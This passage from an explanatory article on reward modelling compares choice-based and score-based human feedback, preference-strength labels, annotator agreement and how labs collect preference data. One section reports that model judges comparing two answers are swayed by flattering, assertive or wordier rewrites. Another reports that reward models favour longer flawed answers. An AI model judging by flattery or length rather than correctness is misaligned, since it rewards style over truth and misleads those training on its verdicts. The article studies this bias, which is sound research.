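and the loss is minus its logarithm. With gaps of 2 for the clear preference and 1 for the slight one, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.53, although the ordinary choice loss would be the same. The method never compares one person's "clear" with another person's "slight", so it avoids the problem of annotators who use the scale differently.

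They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 workers judged each pair of responses. They repeated the training 30 times with each source of strength information and measured accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench. Compared with training on choices alone, using workers' stated strengths raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), while using the agreement among the four workers raised it by 3.0 points. Response times did not help, perhaps because workers also had to answer other questions.

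The strength ratings may have been useful even though they produced only a small gain. Workers had only two levels to choose from, and a ranking needs pairs with different levels, so many ratings could not contribute. Agreement among four people also averages out individual noise, but it requires four judgements per pair. A company that already pays for several judgements per pair can use their agreement instead of asking about strength.

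Asking which of two preferences is stronger also avoids a scale, much as confidence forced choice does. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses such questions to set margins. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered them for a sample of 5,000 preferences. However, the most accurate model in that experiment used rescaled reference values as margins. It classified 64.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 61.5% when every margin was 1 and 61.3% when the reference margins were not rescaled. Accurate strengths evidently helped only on a suitable scale, which is a reason to learn the scale from data.

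Recording strength of preference in finer levels helps if the labels are accurate enough. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) generated its feedback from an existing reward model, which it treated as the truth. Reward models trained on more levels did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and training on five levels worked nearly as well as training on the exact values. No person gave these labels, so the result shows how much strength of preference could help, but not how much of that benefit would remain with human ratings.

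### When the judge is a model

Companies increasingly use language models in place of human judges, and for these model judges the evidence favours scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features could change a model's verdict. They recorded which of two answers each of four judge models preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judges again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge chose between the two answers, but only about 9% when it scored them separately.

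In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so they were equally good on the stated criterion. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but when asked to choose between them, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge comparing two answers side by side seems to look for a difference, and if the relevant qualities are equal, the difference it finds may be stylistic.

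A format whose verdicts rarely change might also miss real differences, so accuracy needs checking too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compares the verdicts of model judges with human preferences on three datasets. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, scores matched human preferences more often than direct choices did, even though the human judgements were also choices. Scores matched 79% of the time for summaries, 74% for helpfulness and 82% for harmlessness, compared with 73%, 68% and 60% for direct choices (averaged over both orders of presentation).

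These results may not carry over to people. In the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues, people usually made fewer errors when they compared two things directly. A model can also give a more finely graded score than a person. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the numbers from 1 to 7, and human annotators don't report such probabilities.

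### What choices leave out

The main argument for scores is that the size of a difference can change which decision is best. Suppose an assistant can give a plain answer that people would score 3, or try an ambitious one that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise scores 0. If a successful ambitious answer scores 4, the attempt averages 3.6 and is better than the plain answer. If a successful one scores 3.2, the attempt averages 2.9 and the plain answer is better. The three possible answers rank in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone can't determine which option is better.

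When enough people judge the same pair, how often they agree can partly show how strong the preference is. But as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, large datasets usually contain each comparison only once, so the model has to infer strength from similar pairs.

Raters can also agree more about a minor difference than about an important one. If 99% of people prefer an answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, the Bradley-Terry model puts the rewards 4.6 apart. If 90% prefer a much more useful answer to a less useful one, the rewards are only 2.2 apart. Reinforcement learning on these rewards would then penalize the spelling mistake more than the lack of usefulness.

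Training a reward model on people's choices can teach it to favour style over correctness, though the choice format is not the only cause. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA trained two reward models on human choices, one using English data and the other using data in other languages, and tested them on pairs with one correct and one flawed answer. The English-trained model picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% when the flawed one was longer. The other model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models learned from choices, so the difference must come from the answers or the annotators.

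A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether both are bad. Choosing the slightly less dangerous of two dangerous answers produces the same label as choosing the better of two excellent ones. This limits how an engineer can use the reward. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on scores gives rewards with a fixed meaning, such as 4 for perfectly helpful, so an engineer can discard every answer below 3. The rewards from their best choice-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

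NVIDIA's annotators could select "Neither response is valid", which would solve part of this problem, but the researchers removed those judgements before training the reward models.

Advocates of choices reply that scores lose information too, since two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is still better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of that agreement could be chance, because annotators had to pick a side and the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements. If annotators guessed "slightly better" for one side or the other at random, three of them would all agree 25% of the time, and at least three out of five would always agree.

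A stronger reply is that the researchers also tried converting scores into choices, and in early experiments this produced worse reward models than asking people to choose. They suspect that people judge answers differently when rating them one at a time. The result supports distinguishing choices people make directly from those derived from their scores, although the researchers give no figures. Bansal and colleagues add that people find it hard to score a response to a complex request, such as a poem in Shakespeare's style, but can still say which of two poems they prefer.

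Asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response recovers some of the information about the size of the difference that a simple choice loses, but people again use the scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one contractor often gave strong judgements, while those from another, who handled the languages other than English, more often answered "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the second group's prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. If training was the cause, weighting the loss by preference strength gives the first contractor's data unjustified extra influence. An engineer could check by having both groups judge some of the same pairs.

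### What laboratories collect

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the developers of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training. The companies that do describe their human data mostly collect choices between responses, often with some extra information.

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators choose the better of two answers and mark the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta combined these choices with public data from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Choices from different sources are easier to combine than scores because they need no common scale. For Llama 3, Meta also had annotators edit some of the chosen answers to improve them. The edited answer was ranked first, followed by the chosen and rejected answers, which gave annotators another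 way to show that the better of the two original answers still had faults.

NVIDIA's 2025 dataset has more than 40,000 pairs of answers. At least three people judged each pair, and they could prefer either answer at one of three strengths or reject both. The researchers trained their standard reward models using strength of preference as a weight.

Apple collects both choices between answers and grades for single answers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained mainly on the choices, with the grades as an additional target that steadies training. Apple's graders disagreed about which answer was better in 20% to 30% of the pairs checked, usually when they also found it hard to judge how helpful the answers were.

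Apple then checked the two formats against each other. It trained a separate reward model to predict where people's choices would match the order implied by the answers' predicted helpfulness, and where the grades would match the predicted rewards. For reinforcement learning, it selected the prompts with the best match. The new set improved results by 4% on Arena Hard and 7% on another automatic test compared with the previous set, but Apple does not separate the effect of this selection from that of other changes to the prompts.
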